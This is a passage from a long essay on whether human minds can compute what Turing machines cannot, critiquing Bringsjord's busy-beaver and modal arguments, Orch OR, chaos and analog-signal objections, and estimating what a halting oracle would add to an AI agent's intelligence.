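5. Steps 3 and 4 contradict each other, so people are not Turing machines.

Step 1 is a theorem, because a machine with no such input would solve the halting problem. The reason for step 4, according to a reviewer of *The modal argument for hypercomputing minds*, is that we can imagine a person carrying out infinitely many steps in a finite time, as Weyl's accelerating machine would, even if physics forbids it. The reviewer adds that someone might find the argument "less than convincing".

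The problem is the meaning of "possible for a person". Suppose Alice's brain runs a program that cannot determine whether U halts on input i. With a different education, Alice might have learned the answer for i, in which case her brain would have been running a different program. It is therefore possible for Alice to get i right, and the same is true of every other input, although she does no more than a Turing machine can in any of these situations. Step 4 is then true, but step 3 does not follow, because something impossible for a program may be possible for a person who happens to be running it.

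Bringsjord could insist that if Alice is a certain machine, she could not have been any other. That would save step 3, but step 4 would then need a new defence. If Alice is a machine, a story in which she finishes infinitely many steps does not describe something she could do. The story therefore supports step 4 only if we assume that she is not a machine, which is the point in dispute.

*Hyperminds* also discusses the objection that the same steps would prove that laptops are not Turing machines, since anyone who can imagine an accelerating person can imagine an accelerating laptop. It replies that step 4 holds for laptops only if they really are hypercomputers. This is a good reply, but step 4 likewise holds for people only if they really are hypercomputers.

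### Always one more value

Bringsjord, Kellett, Shilliday and colleagues (2006), in *A new Gödelian argument for hypercomputing minds*, started from real mathematical progress and described their argument as "formidable, not conclusive". They used Radó's function Σ(n), the largest number of 1s that an n-state machine can leave on a blank tape before it halts. Like S(n), which counts steps, it is non-computable. In outline, the argument is:

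- People have determined the first few values of Σ.
- For any limit on the size of a program, there is a number beyond which no program within that limit gives a correct value of Σ.
- A person who can determine Σ(n) can also determine Σ(n + 1).
- People can therefore determine every value, so they are not programs of limited size.

The claim about programs is correct. If a program outputs a number for every n, then for large enough n, an n-state machine has room for the program, the number n and an instruction to write one more 1 than the program's output. Σ(n) is therefore larger than that output. Only finitely many programs are below a given size, so from some n onwards none of them outputs Σ(n).

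But this applies to a program that receives nothing except n. Mathematicians read, talk to each other and learn new facts, and a program with extra information can go further too. *A Multi-Faceted Attack on the Busy Beaver Problem* (Kellett, 2005) puts the number of six-state machines at about 6 × 10¹⁶. Someone who knew exactly how many of them halt, a number of at most 56 bits, could in principle run them all until that many had stopped, then read off the six-state value. *The Busy Beaver Frontier*, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, lists as an open problem how many bits of extra information it takes to compute each value from the previous one.

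The argument therefore depends on the claim that people can always determine the next busy beaver value. Hertel (2020), who supports the argument, treats this claim as its assumption in *Hypercomputing Minds*. Since people know the first value, the claim implies that they can determine every value and so compute a non-computable function, which is what the argument is supposed to prove. Bringsjord and his colleagues deny that the argument makes people capable of solving any problem given enough time, and say that neither people nor infinite-time Turing machines can solve some problems. That limits human ability but gives no reason to think that people can determine every busy beaver value.

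### Sixty years of busy beavers

Mathematicians know five values of each function.

| States | Most steps, S(n) | Most 1s, Σ(n) | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Radó, 1962 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | Radó, 1962 |
| 3 | 21 | 6 | Shen Lin and Radó, 1965 |
| 4 | 107 | 13 | Allen Brady, 1983 |
| 5 | 47,176,870 | 4,098 | Busy Beaver Challenge, 2024 |

The five-state case was solved 41 years after the four-state case, and computers did much of the work in both. According to the encyclopedia article *Busy beaver*, Brady's program dealt with all but 27 of the difficult four-state machines, and he settled those by inspecting them himself. Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock published the record five-state machine in 1990, but nobody could prove that no other five-state machine ran longer before halting. The Busy Beaver Challenge, an online collaboration of mostly amateurs, proved this in 2024. The proof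 that Blanchard and colleagues describe determines whether each of 181,385,789 machines halts.

People had to devise separate proofs for a few of the hardest machines, such as Skelet #1. But Coq, an ordinary program for checking proofs, verified the whole argument. A program that generated every possible Coq proof in order of length would eventually have found the same one. It would have taken impractically long, but computability doesn't depend on speed.

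Kellett's master's thesis, which Bringsjord supervised, had relied on human judgement for the last step. Kellett claimed to have "cracked" Σ(5) for a variant in which a machine either writes or moves at each step, but not both. His programs left 98 machines undecided, and he concluded from printouts of their behaviour that none halts. Many showed variations on a pattern called a Christmas tree, in which the machine sweeps back and forth, going a little further each time.

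Kellett argued that an observer can be certain from a printout of a machine's run that it never halts, yet may need hours or days to write out a proof. He took this as a sign that visual reasoning is non-computable. But image-recognition programs also give answers without proofs, so a gap between judging and proving is not evidence of hypercomputation. A printout also covers only the start of a run, which is not enough to show that the five-state champion halts and Skelet #1 does not.

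Kellett also claimed to have shown that there is at least one non-halting machine that a person can recognise as non-halting but a Turing machine cannot. No single machine could be an example, because a program that always prints "never halts" gives the right answer for it. To support the claim, he defended Penrose's argument and adapted it to diagrams, so his argument works only if people know that a program covering all their methods would be sound.

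Hertel presented his own progress on the standard five-state problem as further evidence that minds hypercompute. He represented the tape as a pair of numbers, looked for patterns in how they grew and used the patterns to produce automated proofs by induction. This settled 1,468,620 of the 1,676,482 machines that simpler methods had left unsettled. Since the proofs were automated, they are better evidence of what programs can do than of hypercomputation in minds.

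The six-state value was still unknown in 2025. Quanta Magazine (2025) describes how the record grew. A machine discovered in 2007 ran for a number of steps with nearly 3,000 digits. Three years later Pavel Kropitz, a Slovak undergraduate, beat it with a search on 30 computers in a university lab. In 2022 he found a machine that runs for at least

10^(10^(10^…))

steps, with fifteen 10s in the tower, as Aaronson reports in *Busy Beaver Updates*. In June 2025 a contributor to the Busy Beaver Challenge found one that runs longer than a tower of 2s whose height is itself a tower of 65,536 2s. No computer could run these machines to the end, so people have to prove that they halt by reasoning about the patterns they produce.

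These records are only lower bounds. To find the exact value, mathematicians must also show that every six-state machine that has not halted by then never will. One obstacle is a machine called Antihydra. It effectively starts with 8 and repeatedly multiplies by 3/2, rounding down, which gives 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135 and so on. It halts if the odd numbers so far ever outnumber the even ones by more than two to one. Odd and even numbers seem to turn up about equally often, so Antihydra almost certainly runs for ever, but in 2025 nobody knew how to prove it.

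Once machines have enough states, the usual axioms of mathematics cannot determine what all of them do. In *The 8000th Busy Beaver number eludes ZF set theory*, Aaronson announced in 2016 that Adam Yedidia had built a 7,918-state machine whose behaviour standard set theory cannot settle, under reasonable assumptions about consistency. Others reduced this to the 748-state machine that Blanchard and colleagues describe, and Johannes Riebel reached 745 states in 2023. The true threshold could be far lower, and Aaronson asks in his survey whether standard set theory is unable to determine even the 20-state Busy Beaver value.

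Beyond that threshold, people would need new axioms and good reasons to believe them. Each consistent set of axioms that a program can list settles only finitely many values, so people would have to keep finding new axioms forever. Bringsjord's claim about the next value is therefore true only if people can recognise true axioms without limit, and Lucas's argument also depends on this ability. The five values found in six decades are not evidence that people have it.

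### Describing a non-computable function

Bringsjord (2009) offers a simpler argument in *General Intelligence and Hypercomputation*, a two-page paper for a conference on artificial general intelligence. He calls it a "brute fact" that people conceive of non-computable functions and reason about them. If they did not, he points out, there would be no mathematics of hypercomputation, which includes the trial-and-error procedures that Gold and Putnam described in 1965.

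People can reason about such functions without computing them, just as they can prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers without listing them all. Computing the halting function means giving the right answer for every program and input. Defining it takes one sentence, and proving that no program computes it takes a paragraph. Programs can handle both the definition and the proof. For example, the proof checker Lean can check the proof that the halting problem is unsolvable, which is included in Mathlib, its main mathematics library.

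Bringsjord's paper anticipates part of this answer by describing the formal schemes people use in this work as ones that Turing machines' languages cannot directly represent. *Hyperminds* discusses Bringsjord and Michael Zenzen's example of infinitary logic, which allows infinitely long sentences. In this logic, "there are only finitely many things" becomes "there is at most one thing, or at most two, or at most three", and so on without end. Standard first-order logic, the usual formal language of mathematics, has no single sentence with this meaning.

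Nobody has ever written out an infinitely long sentence. Mathematicians write a finite abbreviation, such as "for some whole number n, there are at most n things", and prove facts about it in finite steps that a program can check in set theory. Bringsjord and Zenzen reply that, by Gödel's results, some proofs about whole numbers require infinitary reasoning. Gödel showed that each formal system leaves some truths about whole numbers unproved. It does not follow that people establish those truths by reasoning in infinitely many steps, and every published mathematical proof is finite.

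### Descartes's prediction and the AI systems of 2026

The 2009 paper cites René Descartes's 1637 prediction that two tests would always distinguish machines from people. Machines would never use speech as people do to express their thoughts. They might do some things better than any person, but they would fail at others, because reason is "a universal instrument" whereas a machine needs a special arrangement of parts for each kind of action. Bringsjord wrote that the prediction still stood, and took this as empirical evidence that people hypercompute.

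In 2009 he was right that no machine had general reasoning ability, but non-computability was only one possible explanation. Perhaps nobody had yet written a good enough program, or computers were too slow. Evidence since then counts against the prediction. The AI systems of 2026 run on digital computers, so a Turing machine could do everything they do, given the same inputs and random bits. In the September post *LLMs and self-referentiality*, Aaronson (2026) judged that these systems outperform most people at most intellectual tasks "that are well-defined enough to judge". They also hold conversations on almost any subject, which was Descartes's first test.

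Progress in research mathematics has been especially fast. In September 2025, Aaronson thought AI could help a mathematician who was stuck but "almost certainly can't write the whole research paper" (quoted in Willison, 2025). By the following May, an OpenAI model had settled a question that Paul Erdős raised in 1946, about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős had conjectured that the number grows only barely faster than n. The model found arrangements with about n^(1+ε) such pairs, where ε is roughly 10⁻³⁸ (Aaronson, 2026). Even this tiny excess refutes the conjecture, and the mathematician Will Sawin soon raised the exponent to about 1.014.

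In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in theoretical computer science. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximate methods is as hard as solving some famously difficult problems exactly. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. Aaronson's post "The Mathocalypse" also reports a proof that randomness adds no power to computation with very little memory. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

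In September, before the results of October and November, Aaronson described Penrose as having claimed that AI could never work because no program could capture something about Gödel's theorem and self-reference. Aaronson said that he and most experts think this is wrong. The new systems learned to discuss Gödel's theorem better than most people can through the same training that taught them about everything else, and nobody had to build self-reference into them. Aaronson allows that consciousness might still depend on exotic physics in the brain.

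A defender of Descartes could say that his second test covered all the situations of life, including physical ones, and that AI systems still make mistakes no competent person would make. That may make his prediction literally correct. But Bringsjord's example of general reason was work in logic and mathematics, where AI systems have had some of their most striking successes.

Another reply is that these systems learned from human work. If human mathematicians have non-computable insight, their books and papers might contain some of it, much as Siegelmann and Sontag's weights already contained the answers to halting questions. This would explain how a program could repeat what people had discovered, but not how it could find a new proof, unless computation is enough to get from the old mathematics to the new. Human mathematicians also start from what earlier ones wrote. The first mathematicians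 might have needed a non-computable ability to begin the subject, but Bringsjord gives no evidence that they did.

No number of successes can settle what is possible in principle. AI systems have proved only finitely many theorems, and some open problem may defeat every program but not every person. Bringsjord's evidence has the same limitation, since human mathematicians have also proved only finitely many theorems. The achievements of 2026 remove much of the reason for thinking that mathematics needs more than computation, though they do not prove that minds are computable.

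Bringsjord puts more weight on arguments about what is possible in principle. In Mind Matters' *Transcript 218 Selmer Bringsjord* (2022), he called it "a mathematical impossibility" for machines to build smarter machines that then build even smarter ones. Computability theory supports this claim only if "smarter" means computing something that no Turing machine can. It does not rule out one program writing another that plays better chess or proves more theorems in an hour.

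In 2026 Bringsjord was still recommending the modal argument on his website, as preparation for a forthcoming book on whether AI will match human intelligence. *Will AI Succeed?* (Rapaport 2022) is a draft of the opposing side of a planned debate with Bringsjord. Rapaport agrees that only a logical or mathematical argument could prove some part of cognition non-computable, but observes that no such argument has been generally accepted.

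## Proposed non-computable processes in the brain

Finding a non-computable process in the brain would be better evidence than the arguments from Gödel's theorem or from the achievements of mathematicians. Candidates include quantum events inside neurons, chaotic activity and continuously varying signals. Many people who propose them are trying to explain consciousness, though, and a process could matter for consciousness without making anyone more intelligent.

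### Intelligence and consciousness

In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth defines intelligence by what a system can do, using Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's phrase "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Consciousness is a matter of experience. There is "something it is like" to be a conscious organism, in Thomas Nagel's words. Seth thinks a system could in principle have either without the other. Turing wrote in 1950 that consciousness is mysterious, but he did not think anyone had to solve the mystery before asking whether machines can think.

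In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025) sort fourteen objections to conscious digital machines into three levels taken from the neuroscientist David Marr.

| Level | What digital computers lack, according to the objection | Example | Does it limit what a computer can do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Input and output | The right outputs for some inputs | Lucas's and Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem | Yes |
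| 2. Algorithm | The right method of getting from input to output | Consciousness needs analog processing | No |
| 3. Physical make-up | The right material or physical structure | Consciousness needs the brain's electromagnetic field | No |

The sorting programs bubble sort and merge sort show the difference between the first two levels. They use different methods to produce the same sorted list. Someone could hold that consciousness depends on the method and still agree that both programs can sort. Intelligence in Seth's sense depends on results, so only a first-level objection limits how intelligent a computer could be. Campero and colleagues also place at the first level the worry that the right computation might be intractable. Intractability would be a serious practical limit, but it is different from non-computability.

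### Quantum collapse in microtubules

Penrose concluded from Gödel's theorem that the brain must use non-computable physics, and he looked for it in quantum mechanics. A quantum system can be in a superposition, a combination of several states at once, such as a particle in two places. A measurement finds it in only one of them. Standard theory gives the probability of each result but no reason for the one that occurs. Penrose suggests that superpositions of matter also collapse by themselves, because different arrangements of mass curve spacetime differently and a superposition of two spacetimes is unstable. It lasts for about

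t = ħ / E_G,

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and E_G is the gravitational energy associated with the difference between the two arrangements. The more mass is in superposition, the sooner it collapses.

The anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff suggested that this might happen in the brain's microtubules, which are hollow cylinders about 25 nanometres wide that help cells keep their shape. They are made of tubulin, a protein that can switch between forms. In the theory that Hameroff and Penrose developed, orchestrated objective reduction (Orch OR), many tubulins enter a shared superposition of forms. When the superposition collapses, each tubulin takes a definite form and the person has a moment of conscious experience. The resulting pattern influences when neurons fire.

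*Quantum theories of consciousness* (Ma and Wang, 2026) gives the number of tubulins needed for a collapse. One collapse every 25 milliseconds, to match a well-known rhythm in the brain's electrical activity, requires about 2 × 10¹⁰, as many as a few thousand neurons contain. Since 2014 the theory has also allowed collapses after only 10⁻⁷ seconds, which require about 10¹⁵.

In *How quantum brain biology can rescue conscious free will* (2012), Hameroff attributes to Penrose the idea that a "non-computable factor", a bias from the fine structure of spacetime, influences the choice of the final state.

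Any conclusion about intelligence depends on this step, which is the least developed part of the theory. The formula for t gives the time of the collapse, not its result. A conventional computer could simulate the brain even if the brain were an ordinary quantum computer, though it might need far longer. Penrose needs the choice of state to be neither computable nor random, and to help people reason correctly. He and Hameroff have not supplied a law that would produce such choices. The main reason to expect one is still the argument from Gödel's theorem. Campero and colleagues put that argument at the first level but quantum theories of consciousness at the third.

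Physicists have mostly debated the more basic question of whether superpositions could last long enough in a warm, wet brain. Contact with the surroundings destroys them, a process called decoherence. Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, estimated how quickly this happens. If a neuron were both firing and not firing, about a million sodium ions would be both inside and outside its membrane, some 10 nanometres apart. A single collision with a water molecule is enough to reveal an ion's position and end the superposition, and with a million ions the first such collision comes within about 10⁻²⁰ seconds. Tegmark also considered an electrical disturbance that travels along a microtubule and is in two places at once. A single nearby ion would end that superposition in about 10⁻¹³ seconds. The brain processes relevant to thought take between 10⁻³ and 10⁻¹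 seconds, at least ten billion times longer than either estimate.

Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński replied in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?* that Tegmark had analysed a theory nobody held. In Orch OR, the positions of the atomic nuclei in a tubulin's two forms differ by only about the width of a nucleus, some ten million times less than the 24 nanometres Tegmark assumed. In his formula, a smaller separation makes the superposition last longer. After this and other corrections, they calculated that it would last 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds. They think it could last 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ seconds if ordered water and a gel of the protein actin shield the microtubules.

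The criticism of Tegmark's model is fair, and even the shorter of these times exceeds the 10⁻⁷ seconds that the newer version of Orch OR needs. But the longer times depend on shielding that may not exist in a living neuron. The shorter times come from a corrected version of Tegmark's formula, and Hagan and colleagues themselves consider that formula wrong about temperature because it implies that superpositions last longer in warmer surroundings.

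Ma and Wang describe later laboratory experiments in which energy from absorbed light travelled about 6.6 nanometres along a microtubule, farther than the usual classical account easily explains. Anaesthetics shortened the distance. Experiments have also found that large networks of microtubules emit ultraviolet light collectively, a quantum effect known as superradiance.

*A quantum microtubule substrate of consciousness is experimentally supported* (Wiest, 2025) combines such results with evidence from animals. In Wiest's laboratory, rats given a microtubule-binding drug took longer to lose consciousness under the anaesthetic isoflurane. He also cites brain scans of conscious people that may show quantum entanglement. A critic attributes those signals to ordinary effects of the heartbeat, such as pulsation and blood flow, and Ma and Wang found no independent replication.

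These results suggest that microtubules play some part in anaesthesia, but they do not demonstrate the quantum effects that Orch OR requires. The optical experiments involve electrons excited by light, whereas the theory requires the atomic nuclei in vast numbers of proteins to be in two arrangements at once. *Quantum-Inspired and Non-Classical Approaches to Consciousness* (2026) concludes that there is still no empirical support for long-lived coherence in microtubules at body temperature. In October 2026, *Dimensional convergence at the nanoscale* still argued for measuring it directly. Penrose's account of collapse has no experimental confirmation either. According to *Quantum Models of Consciousness from a Quantum Information Science Perspective* (2025), an experiment has refuted a related model by Lajos Diósi, which predicts that collapsing systems emit radiation. Penrose's version predicts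 no radiation, so the experiment does not rule it out.

Even if all these experiments succeeded, they would show only that the brain uses quantum effects. No finite record of collapses could prove that the choice of states is non-computable. Evidence for that would have to come from a well-tested law of collapse with non-computable consequences.

### Chaos in brain, body and world

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that no computer can match human intelligence, because the brain is a complex system and nobody can build a good enough mathematical model of it to run on a computer. Campero and colleagues summarise part of their case as the claim that consciousness depends on chaotic interaction between brain, body and surroundings, while engineers design digital computers to suppress chaotic effects. Programs can also only approximate the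 equations that describe such interaction. Campero and colleagues place this objection at the first level, so if it were right, it would limit what computers can do.

Chaos makes long-range forecasts of a process fail, but it does not make the process non-computable. A program can also be intelligent without forecasting what a particular brain will do. It does not need to predict what a person will say next week to converse as well as that person does.

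Alice's interaction with her surroundings is not an obstacle either. A computer with a camera or a keyboard receives input from the real world, including the effects of chaos, so it doesn't need to simulate the world. Its actions affect its later input, just as Alice's remarks affect the replies she gets.

A process can be computable even if there is no shortcut to its later states. In *Testing the Machine Consciousness Hypothesis*, Fitz (2025) gives the example of Rule 30, a row of cells in which each cell's next state depends only on its current state and those of its two neighbours. The pattern looks random, but a program can run it step by step, as it can with the Game of Life.

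The science writer Roger Highfield raised a more technical form of the argument in *Digital machines can't even simulate simple chaos faithfully* (September 2026). He asks why anyone should assume that digital computers can reproduce a mind. His example comes from *A New Pathology in the Simulation of Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (Boghosian, Coveney and Wang, 2019), which studies a very simple chaotic rule that multiplies a number between 0 and 1 by a constant β, keeps only the fractional part, and repeats.

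With β = 2, each step shifts the number's binary digits one place to the left and drops the first. For almost every starting value, the exact sequence keeps moving throughout the range from 0 to 1 forever. A computer that stores 23 binary digits has dropped them all after 23 steps, and the result is always 0 from then on. Storing 52 digits only delays this. For fractional values of β, the errors are harder to spot. With β = 3/2, the computer's numbers always end up in one of ten repeating cycles, the longest of which has 11,050 steps. With β = 4/3, some long-run averages are wrong by up to 14 per cent.

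Boghosian and colleagues warn that extra precision would not fix the problem, and that it may also affect simulations of turbulence and molecules. Tufts Now (2019) quotes Coveney as saying that the behaviour of chaotic systems is "richer than any digital computer can capture".

The warning is important for scientists who rely on such simulations, but Coveney's conclusion is too strong. The errors come from floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits, and programs can store numbers in other ways. With exact fractions, a program can follow the repeating cycle 1/3, 2/3, 1/3, which floating-point numbers miss. A program can also use as many digits as the task requires. To follow the doubling rule for a thousand more steps, it needs a thousand more binary digits, which use less memory than a short e-mail. The study itself depends on accurate computation, because Boghosian and colleagues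 measured the errors against true averages that a program can calculate to any desired accuracy.

An even simpler way to produce the right kind of behaviour is for the program to put a random digit in the last place after each doubling. The digits then never run out, and the numbers spread evenly over the range, as they should. The brain's own noise has a similar effect. Highfield states his conclusion for the case in which consciousness depends on faithfully reproducing the dynamics of a living brain, and he offers no reason to think that intelligence depends on this.

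### Continuous signals

Highfield's wider concern is that the brain may be analog, meaning that it represents quantities by continuously varying physical magnitudes, such as voltages. He cites a 2026 review by an MIT team, which proposes that interfering brain waves perform analog computations. In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, Seth (2026) makes the broader claim that continuous and random functions are, strictly speaking, beyond Turing machines, and that biology is full of both. His examples include electromagnetic fields and the flow of neurotransmitters, the chemicals that carry signals between neurons.

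Seth is right in the sense that a Turing machine works with strings of symbols and can never finish writing an endless decimal. But by that standard, even halving a length would be non-computable. Mathematicians who study computation with real numbers use a more practical definition: a function is computable if a program can calculate its value to any accuracy from a sufficiently accurate input. Addition, square roots and the standard equations for a firing neuron are computable in this sense. Pour-El and Richards's wave is non-computable even by this definition, but only because it starts from a state that nobody could prepare.

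Because the brain is noisy, a simulation of it does not need much accuracy. If the noise is one part in a thousand, about ten bits per signal are enough. Hagan and colleagues reject computational accounts of the mind and are also sceptical of analog ones. They point out that neurons release neurotransmitter in separate packets, although the timing of each release can vary continuously.

Seth accepts that digital computers can simulate continuous and random processes, but he objects that a simulation need not have the properties of what it simulates. A simulated rainstorm makes nothing wet, and a simulated brain might likewise have no experiences. Intelligence is different, because a simulation of someone adding two numbers also produces their sum.

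Seth illustrates this with a steam-engine governor. As the engine speeds up, two heavy balls swing outwards and close a valve, without calculating anything. A digital controller could also keep the engine at a steady speed, though it would work quite differently and Seth thinks it would be hopelessly inefficient. He also argues that because some neurons apparently fire to clear waste from their own metabolism, a perfect silicon replacement would need a metabolism too. This is a problem for replacing a brain one cell at a time, but a program can reason well without containing a copy of a neuron.

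Seth describes today's AI systems as "arguably already intelligent, at least in some ways". In his journal article, he says that his arguments are compatible with the modest physical Church–Turing thesis, although he finds the bold thesis unconvincing. His arguments therefore do not require brains to compute anything that a Turing machine cannot. Campero and colleagues place the analog objection at the second level and consider it an open question whether brains compute anything that digital computers cannot. If brains do, the objection belongs at the first level.

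### Possibilities that no list contains

In *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022), Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman argue that no algorithm can be generally intelligent, because general intelligence requires the ability to find new affordances. An affordance is something a situation allows a creature with particular goals and abilities to do.

Kauffman has often used the example of a screwdriver, which can turn a screw, open a tin of paint, wedge a door or, on the end of a stick, spear a fish. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman argue that nobody can list all the uses of such an object in advance, and that no rule derives new uses from old ones. In their view, a program can search only the possibilities its designers built into it. They think organisms can go beyond any such set because they act to keep themselves alive, and anything that helps with this can become useful to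 them. This is a first-level objection, since it describes something that organisms do and computers supposedly cannot.

Nobody can write out every use of a screwdriver, but even if no program can list a whole set, each member may still have a program that produces it. For example, no program lists all the computable infinite sequences of 0s and 1s, although each sequence has a program that prints it. To show that organisms do something non-computable, Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman would need to identify a definite function that organisms compute and no program can, and "the uses of a screwdriver" is too vague to be such a function.

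A fixed set of basic elements also restricts a program less than the argument implies. The alphabet and a few punctuation marks are enough to describe any use of a screwdriver that a person could explain in English, and a program can print all such descriptions by printing every possible string of those characters. Nearly all the strings would be nonsense, so the difficult part is recognising the good ones. People do this with knowledge, imagination and trial and error, and the argument does not show that programs can't. A robot might not need a description at all, because it could find out that a screwdriver holds a door open by pushing one under a door.

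Computers have found possibilities that their designers never listed. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell described an experiment in which a program evolved electronic circuits by random variation and selection. They wanted a circuit that would oscillate, but some of the successful circuits were radio receivers that used the tracks on the circuit board as an aerial and picked up signals from nearby computers. The physical surroundings provided the opportunity, and the program only had to test each circuit and keep the ones that scored well. Organisms also depend on their surroundings for opportunities they did not foresee.

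Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman could reply that Bird and Layzell chose the goal, whereas organisms have goals of their own. This does distinguish most computers from living things, and some philosophers think that only self-maintaining, living systems can be conscious. It is a weaker objection to computer intelligence, because Legg and Hutter's definition measures how well a system achieves its goals, regardless of where those goals came from. A computer could also control a robot that had to find its own energy and spare parts to keep running.

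## What a halting oracle would add to intelligence

People who look for non-computable processes in the brain have said little about how much such a process would help whoever had it. The simplest case is an ordinary AI agent with a halting oracle attached. The oracle immediately and correctly determines whether any program the agent describes would ever stop on a given input.

### Questions the oracle would settle

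Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. For example, 28 = 5 + 23. To settle it, the agent writes a program that goes through the even numbers from 4 up. For each number n, the program tries every p from 2 to n/2 and checks whether p and n − p are both prime. If no p works, it stops. Otherwise it moves on to the next even number. The program runs forever exactly if the conjecture is true, so the agent needs only one query to the oracle.

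Mathematicians have worked on Goldbach's conjecture for almost three centuries. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破* (2026) that the AI model GPT-6 Astra had proved a weaker statement, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two numbers that each have an odd number of prime factors. Such numbers include the primes, which have one prime factor, and numbers such as 8 = 2 × 2 × 2 and 12 = 2 × 2 × 3, which have three. The original conjecture was still open in September 2026.

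The agent could also find out whether a formal system proves a given statement. It writes a program that checks every possible text in order and stops if it finds a proof, then asks the oracle whether the program halts. By doing the same for the statement's negation, it learns whether the system proves the statement, refutes it or does neither. The agent could therefore tell which systems are consistent, and Lucas's argument depends on people having this ability.

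If a proof exists, the agent can use the oracle to find it without a long search. It first finds the length of the shortest proof by asking whether there is one of at most a thousand bits, then two thousand, and so on, and then narrowing the range. Next it asks whether some proof of that length begins with 0, and writes down 0 if so and 1 if not. It finds each remaining bit in the same way, given the bits it has already written. A proof of a million bits takes about a million queries, although searching through all texts of that length would be hopeless.

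The same method finds the shortest program that outputs given data, and the length of that program is the data's Kolmogorov complexity. This would also help an agent that predicts by favouring short programs.

For problems that are slow to solve, the oracle acts as an infinitely fast computer. Suppose a program would take a trillion years to work out whether White can force a win in chess. The agent can write a second program that runs the first and halts only if the result is "yes", then ask the oracle whether the second program halts. The same method works for every NP problem, such as Sudoku on grids of any size. In these problems, a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, even if finding one seems much harder.

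However, the oracle's answers come without reasons. Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean code, and the mathematician Maksym Radziwill complained to Quanta Magazine that it did nothing to answer the question "why?". An oracle's answer of "never halts" would explain even less. The agent could ask for the shortest proof from a given set of axioms, but a true conjecture might have no proof from those axioms.

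### Questions it would leave open

The oracle answers questions about programs, and most questions about the world are not about programs. If Alice has hidden a coin in one of her hands, no query will reveal which hand it is in. The agent could work out the exact consequences of a theory about a disease, but it would still need experiments to test the theory. If radioactive decay is a matter of chance, the agent can at best calculate the probability that an atom will decay in the next minute.

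Some mathematical questions are also beyond the oracle because they are higher in the arithmetical hierarchy. One is whether there are infinitely many twin primes. For any number n, the agent can ask whether there is a pair of twin primes above n. If the answer is ever "no", there are only finitely many. If there are infinitely many, every answer will be "yes", and the answers alone will never rule out a later "no". The agent might still find a proof, but no method would let it answer every question at this level.

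Syropoulos (2009), in *Some Thoughts on Hypercomputation*, argues that if hypercomputation is possible, only specific physical laws could limit what intelligence can achieve. But the diagonal argument applies to every oracle, so it sets limits whatever the laws of physics are. Syropoulos also regards Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's last theorem as solving a non-computable problem, because a Turing machine would have to check infinitely many cases. But a Turing machine can also search for proofs, and it would eventually find Wiles's if it can be written out in a formal system.

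In 2012, the computer scientist Jiří Wiedermann used the hierarchy to argue that human-level intelligence lies no higher than Σ₂, the level that includes the problem of whether a program runs forever on some input. He modelled minds as systems that keep evolving as they interact with the world. Because the difficulty of some Σ₂ problems grows faster than any computable function, he argued that even exponential growth in computing power would not lead to superintelligence, meaning any level above the human one. But an upper limit on human intelligence doesn't show that people reach it. A computer could also be far better than people at science or strategy by being faster and knowing more, without computing anything that a Turing machine cannot.

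### Chaitin's halting probability

In a finite life, the agent will put only finitely many questions to its oracle, so a finite table could hold all the answers. The table can be surprisingly small. Gregory Chaitin defined a number, Ω, whose digits contain the answers to all halting questions in a very compressed form. Take a programming language in which no complete program is the beginning of a longer one, and toss a fair coin for each bit until the bits form a complete program. Ω is the probability that this process produces a program that halts. Any particular program of k bits comes up with probability 2⁻ᵏ, so

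Ω = the sum of 2^(−length of p) over all programs p that halt.

The first n binary digits of Ω are enough to determine which programs of up to n bits halt. If Ω begins 0.101 in binary, for example, it lies between 5/8 and 6/8. If we run all programs in parallel and add 2⁻ᵏ to a running total whenever a k-bit program halts, the total will reach 5/8 after some finite time. Any program of three bits or fewer that is still running will then run forever, because halting would add at least 1/8 and bring the total to at least 6/8, which is more than Ω.

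The first 10,000 bits of Ω, which take up as much space as 1,250 letters of ordinary text, would settle Goldbach's conjecture and every other question that amounts to whether a search program of up to that length halts. Some program prints those bits, since any finite string can be printed, but nobody has a way to find it. The bits of Ω are random in the sense that no program much shorter than n bits can print the first n, and any sound set of axioms determines only finitely many of them.

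Even someone who had the digits of Ω could make little use of them, because the running total approaches Ω so slowly that the time it takes to match the first n digits eventually outgrows every computable function of n. An agent with an oracle gets its answers at once, without having to find a table first. It can also answer for programs of any length, including those too long for the table to cover. But someone who saw only the answers it gave in its lifetime could not rule out that it was reading them from a table.

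### Three hundred nurses

The cost of finding an answer also limits agents on problems that have nothing to do with endless computations. Suppose a hospital has to assign each of 300 nurses to either days or nights. There are various rules, such as "Alice works nights, or Bob works nights, or Carol works days". The number of possible rotas is

2³⁰⁰ ≈ 2 × 10⁹⁰,

about ten billion times the number of atoms in the observable universe. A computer that checked a billion billion rotas per second would need more than 10⁵⁴ times the present age of the universe to go through them all.

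An agent with a halting oracle would need about 300 queries. It would write a program that tries every rota with the first nurse on days and halts only if it finds one that obeys the rules, then ask the oracle whether the program halts. After fixing the first nurse's shift, it would ask about the second nurse's, and so on. A much weaker device that solved only NP problems in one step would do equally well here.

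Ordinary programs don't have to check every rota. If each rule mentions only two nurses, a fast method always works. Rules about three nurses can make the problem much harder, but many real examples have enough structure for good programs to solve them quickly. Every known method still takes exponential time on the hardest cases, and there is no evidence that people do better.

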